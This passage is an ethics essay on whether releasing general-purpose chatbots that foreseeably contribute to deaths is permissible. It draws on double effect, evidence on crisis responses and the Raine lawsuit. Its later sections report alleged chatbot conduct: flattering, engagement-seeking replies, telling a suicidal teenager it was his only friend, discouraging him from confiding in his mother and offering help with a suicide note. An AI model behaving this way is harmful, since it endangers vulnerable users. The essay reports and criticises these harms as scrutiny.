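# Double effect and foreseeable statistical harm in deploying general-purpose AI

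## The decision, the terms and a worked example

A general-purpose AI system is one that people can use for many tasks its developer did not individually choose, such as a public chatbot. A developer that releases such a system to hundreds of millions of people can expect it to contribute to some deaths and prevent others. Whether such a release is morally permissible, and on what conditions, is a question in the ethics of risk imposition, which deals with exposing people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. The question is older than AI, since vaccines and medicines also kill a few of the people who take them and save many more.

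A release includes both the launch and the developer's choice of safeguards and limits, such as which requests the system refuses and when in a conversation it urges a user to seek help. Different safeguards on the same underlying model lead to different numbers of expected deaths, so a developer is rarely deciding only whether to release.

The decision is unusual because of its scale. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If a system has one billion users and using it adds 1 in 10 million to each person's chance of dying in a given year, the expected result is 100 deaths a year, even though hardly anyone would change their habits over a risk that small. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies from using the system in a given year is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000,000. That is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, a decimal point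 followed by 43 zeros before any other digit. In 95 years out of 100, the number of deaths would be between roughly 80 and 120.

A small firm with 10,000 users and an identical product would expect one death in a thousand years, and could honestly hope for none. Each user runs the same risk with either company, but only the large developer can be almost certain that people will die.

Treating the deaths as independent is a simplification. A faulty update reaches every user at once, so real deaths might cluster, with few in some years and many in others, around the same average. The risk figure is also far less certain than the arithmetic based on it. But the conclusion holds despite large errors. If the true risk were 1 in a billion, a hundred times lower, the chance of at least one death in a year would still be about 63%.

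In January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the problem in similar terms in a public exchange with Elon Musk, reported by TechRadar. He wrote that almost a billion people use ChatGPT and that some of them "may be in very fragile mental states". He said the company had to protect those users while keeping the tool useful to everyone else.

### Three routes to a death

A system contributes to a death when it is one of the causes without which the death would probably not have happened when it did. It does not have to be the only cause, and it can contribute through harmful advice or encouragement, misuse against other people, or a failure to help.

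General-purpose AI can harm users most directly by giving harmful advice or encouragement. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. In transcripts the family gave to PolitiFact, he told the chatbot that it was his only friend. According to court records, its reply ended, "I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." His parents allege that such replies contributed to his death.

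Attorneys general made wider allegations of this type in October 2026, when eight US states sued OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it has strong protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect". Earlier that year, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI had asked the public to reserve judgment on the mental health cases, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

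In cases of misuse, a user uses the system to harm somebody else. The eight states allege this too, saying that ChatGPT has helped people plan violent attacks. Florida, which had sued in June 2026, combined both kinds of harm in one complaint. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the complaint cites Raine's death and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says that ChatGPT merely provided factual information and is not responsible for the shooting, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). Families of victims of that attack and of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have also sued. Their suits are among the more than 20 that WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged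 safety lapses* counted.

Misuse differs from harmful advice in two morally important ways. With misuse, the release leads to a death only through another person's deliberate act. The victim also may never have used the product, so nobody can say that they accepted its risks in return for its benefits.

A failure to help is less visible than either, because the system does nothing dramatic. For example, it replies too calmly when somebody describes an emergency. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave fifteen chatbots written psychiatric cases, each in a single message containing every fact needed to judge its urgency. In 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours when the person needed one immediately. Often the chatbot had recognised a severe deterioration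 but discounted it because a standard warning sign, such as current violence, was missing.

Another test produced a much worse figure. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* summarises a study in *Nature Medicine* in which ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for medical questions, rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. That study covered 21 clinical fields and a single product, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing. Both come from tests on invented patients, and neither measures deaths.

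Of the 786 wrong answers that Weilnhammer and colleagues recorded, 763 were too urgent, and ChatGPT Health overrated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases. Setting a safeguard involves trade-offs of this kind, since a developer could presumably miss fewer emergencies by making the system even more alarmist, but this would send more healthy people to hospital.

Whether a failure to help counts as contributing to a death depends on what would have happened without the release, which is the baseline. Suppose a man with chest pain dies the same night a chatbot advises him to see a doctor in two days. If he would otherwise have called an ambulance, the system contributed to his death. If he would otherwise have gone to bed, the release made no difference to him, although a better system would have saved him. The second case adds no death to the harm side, but it leaves the number of deaths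 prevented lower than it could have been.

### Terms for the moral arguments

An effect is intended if it is the agent's end or means, and merely foreseen if the agent expects it but it is neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard illustration of two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The other attacks a military target knowing that the same number of nearby civilians will die. The civilian deaths contribute only to the first pilot's plan.

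Double effect is the doctrine that a harm may sometimes be permissible as a foreseen side effect when causing it as a means would be wrong. AI developers resemble the second pilot in at least this respect, since they gain nothing from users' deaths. Even Florida's complaint, as the ABA Journal quotes it, alleges a race for market position and large fortunes "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", which accuses them of foresight and greed rather than intent to kill. But a death is not excusable merely because it was foreseen rather than intended. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor aims only to relieve the pain. The good must be weighty enough to justify the harm, and the agent must look for less harmful ways of achieving it.

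Another distinction is between identified and statistical victims. An identified victim is a particular person known in advance to be the one harmed or at high risk. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, gives the example of someone lying injured in a wrecked car on a certain street corner, and adds that "we need not know their names". A statistical victim is someone who is expected to be harmed but whom nobody can yet pick out. On the day of a release, almost all the victims are statistical. Some are later identified, and their grieving parents may hire lawyers. Most of the people the system saves are never identified, because a user who got good advice and lived may have no way of knowing that they would otherwise have died.

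A related distinction is whether a release is judged ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by what finally happens to each person. The two judgments can differ for a single user. Someone whose overall risk of death falls because of a chatbot is better off ex ante, but may still be one of the few who die because of it.

Aggregation means adding up different people's gains and losses. Most people do it without noticing when they say that saving five people is better than saving one. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek denied even this. *Schelling on Numbers* recounts his claim that someone who can save either a larger or a smaller group should flip a coin, so that each person has an equal chance.

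Many contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject, want to avoid settling moral questions by adding up harms and benefits across people. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the legal scholar Fried (2015) argues that many of their principles are aggregation under another name. She thinks the rest work only in a few unusual cases and "would rule out all action" if people applied them to everyday conduct that carries some risk to others. Releasing a chatbot to a billion people is conduct of this kind.

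### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A system has 1 billion users. Each year it contributes to 100 deaths and prevents 1,000, compared with what would have happened if the developer had never released it. To keep the sums simple, the example assumes that everyone who dies or survives because of the system is a user, which excludes bystanders harmed through misuse, and it counts every death equally.

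In version A, harm and benefit fall evenly on all users. Each user's risk rises by 1 in 10 million from the harm and falls by 1 in 1 million from the benefit.

In version B, all 100 deaths occur among 1 million vulnerable users, people whose risk from the system is much higher than average, such as those in a mental health crisis. Each of these users has an added 1 in 10,000 risk of death. The prevented deaths are still spread evenly over all billion users, so only one is expected in this group.

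Version C has the same 100 deaths in the same vulnerable group, but 300 of the 1,000 prevented deaths would also have been in that group. This could happen if the system sometimes makes a crisis worse but more often helps the person through it.

| Version | Group | Users | Deaths the system contributes to | Deaths it prevents | Net change in each user's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All users | 1 billion | 100 | 1,000 | down 0.9 in 1 million |
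| B | Vulnerable | 1 million | 100 | 1 | up 99 in 1 million |
| B | Everyone else | 999 million | 0 | 999 | down 1 in 1 million |
| C | Vulnerable | 1 million | 100 | 300 | down 200 in 1 million |
| C | Everyone else | 999 million | 0 | 700 | down about 0.7 in 1 million |

The three versions differ only in how the deaths are distributed. In each, the release prevents 1,000 deaths a year and causes 100, so 900 fewer people die each year than would have died without it. Someone who judges by the total alone has no reason to prefer one version to another.

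Version B differs sharply from A and C in how it changes each person's prospects ex ante. Versions A and C lower every user's risk, while version B lowers it for 999 million people and raises it for 1 million. Those 1 million in effect take on extra risk for a benefit that goes almost entirely to others. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses a similar conflict in public health between the principles of saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, and version B creates that conflict within a single product.

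The versions look alike again when judged ex post. Each leaves 100 people dead who would otherwise have lived, and the favourable odds beforehand are little comfort to their families. The distinction between intended and foreseen effects doesn't separate the versions either, because the developer intends none of the deaths.

The case for version C is less secure than it looks, because the 100 who die and the 300 who survive are different people. The claim that every vulnerable user gains holds only as long as nobody can tell them apart. Suppose the developer learned that all the deaths fall in one half of the group and all the rescues in the other. Half a million people would then carry an added risk of 2 in 10,000 with no offsetting benefit, and for them version C would be worse than version B.

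Even a developer who cares only about totals would also need different safeguards in different versions. Suppose it could exclude the vulnerable million without any other loss. In version B, this would prevent all 100 deaths and forfeit one rescue, raising net lives saved from 900 to 999. In version C, the same exclusion would forfeit 300 rescues, and net lives saved would fall to 700. Version A has no such group to exclude.

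## What has been measured: deaths, benefits and how far either can be attributed to AI

The invented example began with known numbers of deaths on both sides. For real systems, instead of counting deaths, researchers and companies have mostly measured things that bear on them, such as how many users seem to be in crisis, how good a chatbot's replies are, and whether people feel better after a few weeks of using one.

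### Users who show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week around 0.15% of users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and around 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

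If the rates from October 2025 still held for ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, 1.8 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed descriptions of how distress appears in conversations, having outside experts review them, and using a system to flag matching conversations. When a condition is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million are planning suicide, and that a detector catches 800 of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It then flags about 1,800 people, more than half of them by mistake. If it wrongly flags one in 500, the total rises to about 2,800, although the number planning suicide is still 1,000. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change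 materially. It did not publish the detector's error rates with the estimates.

Even a perfect detector would only count people who were in distress while using ChatGPT. Some of them were suicidal before they opened it, and may have opened it for that reason.

OpenAI also reported that an updated version of its GPT-5 model gave fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards than the August 2025 version. In real use, the rate of such replies fell by 65% in conversations about suicide and in those showing signs of psychosis or mania, and by about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance. OpenAI gave no starting rate for real use, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. It also reported that acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% in a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

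Those scores come from automated grading against OpenAI's own standards. Clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o and found that it gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, so any measured improvement depends partly on who rates the replies.

The number of bad replies can also rise while their rate falls. A 2.9-fold increase in risky conversations, for example, would roughly cancel a 65% cut in the rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses OpenAI's figures to argue that chatbot use has grown faster than replies have improved. The argument assumes that OpenAI's figures apply to other companies' chatbots, which became a riskier assumption as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% during 2024 and 2025. It also concerns bad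 replies, most of which presumably do not lead to a death.

### Altman's 1,500 deaths a week

Altman gave a rougher figure in an interview with Tucker Carlson, which Fortune reported in September 2025. He said that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week. If 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 a week may have talked to it and died anyway. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. The World Health Organization's total of about 720,000 suicides a year works out to about 13,800 a week, which would lower Altman's figure to about 1,400.

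Altman's figure of 1,500 a week is the number of people who use ChatGPT and die by suicide. A weather app with as many users would have a similar number. The figure doesn't show ChatGPT's effect, which depends on how many of its users would have died by suicide without it. If that number is 1,400 a week, ChatGPT causes a net 100 deaths a week. If it is 1,600, ChatGPT prevents a net 100.

Altman's figure of 1,500 is also an estimate. It is accurate only if ChatGPT users die by suicide about as often as everyone else, and they may not. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries. More than 80% of the world's people live in those countries, so suicide is on average more common in richer ones. If ChatGPT's users live disproportionately in rich countries, the true figure could be higher than 1,500.

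The figure is still useful for comparison with OpenAI's 0.15%. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, and 0.15% of them is 1.2 million. Even if all 1,500 people who died had shown explicit signs of suicidal planning that week, 799 out of every 800 users who showed such signs would have survived the week. These signs are therefore a poor predictor of who will die, which makes it hard to apply strict safeguards only to the few users who need them.

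By Altman's figure, if ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, the number of deaths would change by 15 a week, or about 780 a year. That is about 0.1% of the world's suicides, far too few to show up in the global total.

### Tests of what chatbots reply

A rough estimate of the deaths caused by bad replies would multiply three numbers: how many risky conversations there are, what share of them get a bad reply, and how often a bad reply leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened. An estimate of deaths prevented would need the corresponding numbers for good replies. OpenAI's figures are evidence about the first number, and tests of chatbots are evidence about the second. These tests have become much more thorough since 2024.

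*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 888 chatbot replies to 222 questions that a patient or parent might ask, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. The replies came from the free public versions of four chatbots in late 2024, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written each reply compared it with what a qualified specialist would write.

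They judged 21.6% of Claude's replies problematic, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. Most of the problematic replies were merely incomplete or inaccurate. The share of replies that could harm someone who acted on them ranged from 5% for Claude to about 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. For example, several chatbots suggested giving water to infants, which can kill them. The most common fault was answering without first asking about the patient.

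Draelos and colleagues point out that 43 million Americans ask chatbots a medical question every month, so if even 5% of the replies were unsafe, there would be over 2 million unsafe replies a month. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for medical questions in general, because the researchers chose requests for advice on diagnosis or treatment, where a mistake is most dangerous. Only one physician judged each reply. The researchers had no equivalent figure for doctors. They suspect that doctors give unsafe answers far less often, but many patients who use a chatbot would otherwise have only a search engine or no advice at all.

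All four models are now old. Weilnhammer and colleagues' 2026 test on psychiatric emergencies used newer chatbots, but its task was too different for a comparison to show much about progress.

Replies to suicidal users are harder to judge, because a reply can be unhelpful without containing anything false. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 mental health clinicians and trainees to play fictional clients. In each message the client revealed another risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt. The clinicians rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, a model whose code and training data are public.

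The model nearly always expressed empathy and suggested seeking support, but it named a specific source of help in only 41% of replies and invited the client to keep talking in only 14%. By the seventh message, it was only about a sixth as likely to invite further conversation as at the start. Clinicians generally regard direct, continued conversation about suicide as protective, so Judd and colleagues treat this withdrawal as a hazard in itself. However, they tested only one model, and they measured how well it followed clinical guidelines rather than any effect on people.

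Two larger tests cover newer models. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put 30 questions to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout in March 2026. They asked each question 100 times through each company's public website and 100 times through its application programming interface (API), which other developers use to build products on a model. Clinicians had previously rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question directly.

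For the most dangerous questions, the chatbots gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time on the public websites and 24.8% through the API. For the next most dangerous group, the rates were 48.4% and 80.1%. Some direct answers are appropriate, since telling a suicidal person who asks for advice to call a crisis line counts as one. Still, the gap for the most dangerous questions suggests that much of the protection comes from safeguards that companies add around the model. A teenager talking to a video game character that runs on the same model may not have that protection.

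In September 2026, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 simulated conversations. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The simplest test was whether a chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply. Every chatbot passed, and the first reply included this recommendation in 99.7% of conversations.

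The chatbots differed greatly in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five comparisons between two versions of the same product, the newer version stopped sooner. Persistence in OpenAI's two products fell by about half. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

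Nepal and colleagues are cautious about interpreting this apparent decline in safety, because nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent model, almost never asked whether the user was safe. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Only 2% of all replies that urged the user to get help asked what was stopping them. The researchers used the API, and Cantor and colleagues' results show that the public apps can behave quite differently.

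A year earlier, OpenAI's clinicians had found its newer model better than the older one. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models and different standards, but a company that reported only how its new models compare with its old ones would give the public too favorable a picture.

### Trials of chatbots for mental health

Tests on invented users cannot show whether real users get better or worse. For that, researchers need to compare people who use a chatbot with similar people who do not, ideally by assigning people to the two groups at random.

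Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested ordinary ChatGPT, which makes their trial unusually relevant to general-purpose AI. The trial followed 147 adults in three groups for three weeks. One group used a therapy chatbot, another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third did neither. On a standard depression questionnaire, ChatGPT users improved by 0.44 standard deviations compared with the third group. That would mean the average ChatGPT user was doing better than about two thirds of the group without a chatbot. The therapy chatbot worked about equally well.

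The result is encouraging but tentative. A second depression questionnaire showed no significant effect for either chatbot, and neither did the measures of anxiety and wellbeing. The researchers tested four outcomes but did not correct for this when comparing ChatGPT with no chatbot, so a single positive result could be due to chance. The participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Most importantly for questions about deaths, the researchers excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. This was a sensible precaution, but it left out many of the people a chatbot could most help or harm.

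Chatbots designed for therapy have more evidence behind them. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds a similar improvement in depression (0.40 standard deviations). It finds no significant effect on anxiety across eight studies.

News coverage of such trials can make the effects sound larger than they are. Refractor's *AI in Health* reports that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users of a therapy chatbot called Therabot. That figure compares users' symptoms before and after four weeks, but depression often eases somewhat without treatment. Therabot's effect is how much more its users improved than the control group did, which is less than 51% if the control group also improved.

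*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app with US students, shows why a control group matters. Students without the app became less lonely over the semester, probably because they were settling in, but students with the app improved faster. Only that difference in speed can be attributed to the app. Without a control group, the researchers might have attributed the whole improvement to it.

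Some trials compare one kind of chatbot with another. They can help a developer choose between designs, but they cannot show whether people would be better off without the product. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that a 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues compared ways of talking to a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that stayed off chatbots.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment that randomly assigned people to an AI that sought a relationship with them or one that avoided it. People felt better right after talking to the relationship-seeking AI, but this effect shrank with repetition, and their mental and social health did not improve over the month. Users can therefore sincerely report that a chatbot helps them every evening even if it leaves them no better off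 in the long run.

These trials were all too small and too short to detect an effect on suicide. Relieving depression plausibly prevents some suicides, but a few people could be seriously harmed even if fairly healthy volunteers improve modestly on average.

### What users say, and what surveys can show

Chatbot users have reported both benefits and harms. In a study published in 2024, Maples and colleagues surveyed users of the companion chatbot Replika, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

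One percentage can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other, because the surveys covered different people and products, and a chatbot can encourage a thought without changing what someone does. Someone whose suicidal thoughts stopped during a conversation may be right that it saved them, but such thoughts can also pass on their own. Surveys also reach only living people, so they can include those a chatbot helped but will miss any deaths it contributed to.

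Larger surveys compare heavy and light users. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports that among 20,847 people, daily users of generative AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The link was strongest among younger users. AI use might worsen depression, depressed people might turn to AI more, or something else, such as unemployment, might lead to both.

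There is some direct evidence that depressed people use chatbots differently. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers 187,093 conversations from 766 people who also filled in a depression questionnaire. Participants with more symptoms talked to ChatGPT more about mental health, loneliness and relationships, often late at night. Low mood may drive at least some of this use, but the use may also make the mood worse. ChatGPT did not direct these participants to professional help more often than it did other users.

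The researchers also tried to detect depression from the participants' language. Given one participant with at least moderate symptoms and one without, their method would correctly tell which was which about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed the same users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters. It reports that people who kept using chatbots for companionship later had lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with other people. This is better evidence of harm than a single survey because it helps to establish whether the chatbot use or the lower wellbeing came first, but a bereavement or breakup between the two surveys could still produce the same pattern.

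Reports of individual cases are the weakest basis for a total. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 36 cases in 71 news articles, including alleged psychosis and suicide, and notes that the accounts come mostly from journalists rather than verified clinical records. Journalists are much more likely to hear about a death than about someone who calmed down and went to sleep after using a chatbot. Harms can also go uncounted. Draelos and colleagues observe that when a patient is seriously harmed after bad medical advice, nobody is likely to search their chatbot history.

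### AI support for clinicians in Kenya

Some of the strongest evidence on physical health comes from studies at Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. An AI tool built on OpenAI's models reads the officers' notes and suggests improvements. Unlike a public chatbot, the tool advises a trained clinician rather than the patient, but the studies involved real patients and one was a large randomised trial.

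For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024. The AI made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%) and reduced a risk already present in the clinician's notes in 118 (8.0%). Clinicians fully or partly followed 67 of the potentially harmful recommendations, but follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result. The errors varied in seriousness, so the similar counts do not show that harm and benefit cancelled out.

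A later version of the tool, which activated automatically at important moments, seemed to work better. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Fewer errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients, and several of the paper's authors work at Penda.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the AI group had five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one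 more, so the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians with the AI did write better notes and treatment plans.

Six patients died during the trial across both groups. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided against extending the trial. The patients were ill enough to visit a clinic. Deaths in any two-week period are much rarer among ordinary chatbot users, so a study of them would have to be even larger.

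### What a net figure would require

The number that matters for the moral arguments is the net change in deaths among users. To calculate it, one would subtract the death rate each group of users would have had without the system from the group's death rate with it, multiply the difference by the number of people in the group, and add up the results. None of the studies above does this. The incident-monitoring paper comes closest to a figure for a whole population, but it concerns bad replies and leaves out the benefits.

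The death rate without the system is the hard part to estimate, since nobody can observe it for people who have the system. A comparison group can provide an estimate, but it would have to be huge. The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. A study would need about 17 million people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in that rate. At the same rate, one suicide would be expected among Sehgal and colleagues' 766 participants in about 15 years.

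Only large developers have that many users. They could give a new version to a random half of a billion users and reach the necessary size in under two weeks. A 1% change, or about 900 deaths a year among a billion users, would take about three and a half years to detect. Because this kind of study compares two versions of a system, it could guide the choice of safeguards but could not show whether the release as a whole saves lives. Comparing people with and without access, for instance by offering free subscriptions at random, would come closer, but many people in the comparison group would use a chatbot anyway.

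Either study would have to link accounts to death records. Accounts do not always include real names, countries keep death records differently, and many users would object to a company matching their private conversations with a death register. An independent body could do the matching and release only totals, which would reduce the privacy problem but not remove it.

Researchers would also need to break the results down by age and mental health. Deaths could fall among users overall but rise among people in crisis, as in version B of the invented example. But each subgroup includes fewer people, so the estimates for vulnerable users would be less certain than the estimate for all users.

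Even an accurate net figure would not identify the individual victims. If a group that would have had 100 suicides has 110, at least ten people died who would otherwise have lived, but the totals cannot show which people. Transcripts can provide evidence for or against a chatbot having contributed to a particular death, but they cannot settle what the person would have done without it.

A study of users would also miss bystanders whom a user harmed with the system's help, and bystanders who benefited because a user got good advice. And the answer depends on what "without the system" means. If only ChatGPT disappeared, many of its users would move to another chatbot, perhaps a less careful one. The effect of one company's release could then be close to zero even if chatbots as a whole cause or prevent thousands of deaths.

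## What lawsuits and company statements show about foresight and precautions

Court filings contain long transcripts, internal rules and monitoring records, which surveys and research trials lack. These can show how a conversation went wrong, what the developer knew at the time, and which precautions it could have taken but did not. But the number of lawsuits cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots contribute to deaths, because lawyers choose which cases to bring and families sue only over conversations they have found. Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide.

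Every moral argument about a release depends partly on what the developer knew and what precautions it took. A developer that had no reason to expect deaths is in a different moral position from one that expected them and did little to prevent them. The fullest public record concerns OpenAI.

### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. According to the *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by the end of the year, and died on April 11, 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from opening up to his mother, and offered to help him write a suicide note.

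They also allege that OpenAI's systems recorded the crisis as it developed. Software that scores messages for signs of self-harm flagged 377 messages in his conversations, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age. His parents say OpenAI did not end the conversations or start any emergency procedure.

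If this is right, Adam was no longer just a statistical victim by the spring of 2025, because OpenAI's computers held enough information to pick him out. That does not mean any employee knew about him. Someone would have had to set up a process for acting on the scores, and his parents complain partly that there wasn't one.

OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. According to Carrier Management (2025), it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the company listed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes of the death.

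OpenAI said that Adam's family had quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check this claim. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to PC Gamer. He added, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that the company had no explanation for the replies Adam received in his last hours.

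The two sides disagree less about the facts than they appear to. The family's own complaint quotes a message from Adam saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. It also describes ChatGPT repeatedly suggesting that he reach out for help and then carrying on with the conversation. There could therefore have been both a hundred referrals and hundreds of flagged messages. The referrals are weak evidence of adequate care, because a suggestion that has failed dozens of times is unlikely to work the next time.

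Adam's history is relevant to causation because it makes it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT, but it does not rule out that ChatGPT contributed. If anything, his history counts against OpenAI on precautions, because a user who discloses years of suicidal thoughts is the kind of user the safeguards were for.

The "unforeseeable use" defence is the least convincing part of OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit. It may have been partly a formality, since defendants often list every defence they might need. But OpenAI had written rules for conversations about self-harm since 2022, and companies do not usually write rules for conversations they don't expect. Its ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm is also evidence that it expected such conversations.

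### What OpenAI knew about GPT-4o

OpenAI changed those rules shortly before it launched GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine case, in May 2024. A July 2022 guideline quoted by TIME required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm with a reply such as "I can't answer that". Under the new version, ChatGPT was not to "change or quit the conversation", and it was also not to encourage self-harm. The Raines allege that in February 2025 OpenAI went further and removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content, requiring only that ChatGPT take extra care. Edelson told TIME that the company had deliberately relaxed its safeguards to "prioritize engagement".

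The 2022 and 2024 wording is documented, but the motive for the change is an allegation. The change also has a good clinical reason, since a flat refusal can leave someone alone when they most need help.

The February 2025 change only partly fits the family's account. The family says Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, but also that ChatGPT was already discussing methods with him in January, before the change. In addition, a guideline describes how a company wants its model to behave, and the model may not follow it.

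The more serious allegations concern the launch itself. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes lawyers for seven other plaintiffs as saying that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", or far too ready to agree with and flatter users. The Raines allege that OpenAI shortened safety testing and overrode advice to delay because it was competing with Google. They also say it gave the model memory, a humanlike manner and a tendency to prolong conversations in order to make users dependent. Arshad's *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (2025) reports that the Raines' lawyers promised to prove that the company had rushed. The complaint does not yet name the employees who supposedly overrode the advice. The doctrine of double effect raises the question of whether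 designing for dependence would make harm part of the company's means.

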